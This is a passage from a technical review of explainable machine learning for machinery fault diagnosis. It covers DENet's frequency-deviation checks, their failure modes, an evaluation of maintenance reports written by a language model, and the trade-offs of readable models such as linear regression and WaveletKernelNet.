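Confidence detected errors better than the deviation did on both data sets, and adding the deviation raised the AUROC by only 0.001 and 0.002. The deviation can therefore supplement confidence but not replace it. It is mainly useful for finding errors that the classifier makes confidently. On Paderborn, 14 fault diagnoses with confidence above 99% were wrong. Flagging every diagnosis above that confidence that deviated by more than 10 Hz would catch 7 of them but raise 905 alarms, so an engineer would review about 130 alarms to find each error. That is worthwhile if a review takes minutes, but not if it means opening a gearbox.

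Across all fault diagnoses on Paderborn, 0.03% of those with a deviation under 5 Hz were wrong, compared with 15.3% of those with a deviation over 20 Hz. Reviewing every diagnosis with a deviation above 10 Hz would mean checking 11% of them and would catch 216 of the 230 errors.

However, the estimated frequency is a learned output, not a measurement. Each input lasted 16 ms on Paderborn, about 1.2 intervals between outer-race impacts, so the network could hardly measure their rate. Chen and colleagues presume that it relies on features such as how fast the ringing dies away. Stretching the signals does not force the network to use the impacts, because it also shifts the resonance. On the Jiangnan data, the network's average error was 6.1 Hz, compared with 9.4 Hz for the best fixed guess for each class, so it does use some information about speed.

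The estimated frequency does not explain the classification either. Feeding random numbers into the part of the network that estimates the frequency made the estimates useless, but accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. The classifier can evidently reach its answer without the estimate, so a value near BPFO supports the diagnosis but does not show how the network made it.

Both outputs also depend on the same internal features, so they can be wrong together. In one run on Paderborn, DENet labelled 182 recordings of damaged bearings as healthy. The check missed all of them because it covers only predicted faults. Extending it to healthy predictions would probably not help, because the estimated frequency for most of the misclassified inner-race faults was close to the shaft rate, as it should be for a healthy bearing. A separate envelope analysis on a long recording is a better check because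 it does not depend on the network.

All the damage in these tests was artificial. The researchers also split the data by short segments, so the training and test data came from the same bearings, and the results may be worse on new ones.

A language model then wrote maintenance reports from DENet's output. Three evaluators with experience in vibration analysis and maintenance compared 100 pairs of reports without knowing which model wrote each one. They scored a fine-tuned model 4.50 out of 5 for technical accuracy, against 3.54 for the same model given only detailed instructions. Fine-tuning also cut the share of reports with unsupported claims from 12% to 2%. The evaluators judged whether the reasoning fitted DENet's output and normal practice, so a report on one of the 182 missed faults could score highly by clearly describing a healthy bearing.

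### Models built to be readable

An engineer needs fewer of these checks if people can read the model directly. In *Condition monitoring machine learning explanations by design*, Amin, Brown and colleagues advise engineers to consider the users and the limits of explanation tools while designing the model, when they can still choose a readable one.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate, but not always. In Amin's thesis, models predicted the next vibration level for a gearbox in a boiler feed pump from recent levels and the position of a valve. Linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.0014, the same as a random forest, and boosted trees had 0.0015. Averaging all three reduced the error by about 4%, to 0.001345, but made the model much harder to read. In the thrust-bearing case, linear regression explained 99% of the variation and the tree models 72% to 77%. These tasks favour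 simple models, because the next value of a slowly changing quantity is usually close to the last one.

Fault classification is harder. The envelope rule is fully readable, but at Paderborn it raised far more false alarms than the convolutional network. One compromise, which did best on unfamiliar Case Western bearings, is to give a conventional model hand-made features such as the heights of the fault peaks. Designing these features takes expert work, and a forest of many trees still needs SHAP or something similar to explain a single alarm.

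Other designs make only part of a network readable. WaveletKernelNet, which Chen and colleagues describe, uses wavelets (short oscillations of adjustable frequency) as the filters of its first layer. An engineer can see which frequency bands these filters respond to, but nobody can read how the later layers combine the results. Such networks typically do not report these bands for each diagnosis, so the engineer learns about the model in general and not about the particular alarm.

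Even a readable model needs careful presentation. Amin explained the linear regression with SHAP because its coefficients alone meant little to pump engineers, but misread one of the resulting plots. He correctly states that a higher previous bearing position raises the prediction, but then says that increasing the position would lower the prediction at one moment when that feature had a negative SHAP score. Both cannot be true in a linear model. For example, if the weight is 0.9, the average position is 2 and the current position is 1.5, the SHAP score is 0.9 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.45. The score is negative because the position is below average, and raising the position would still raise the prediction.
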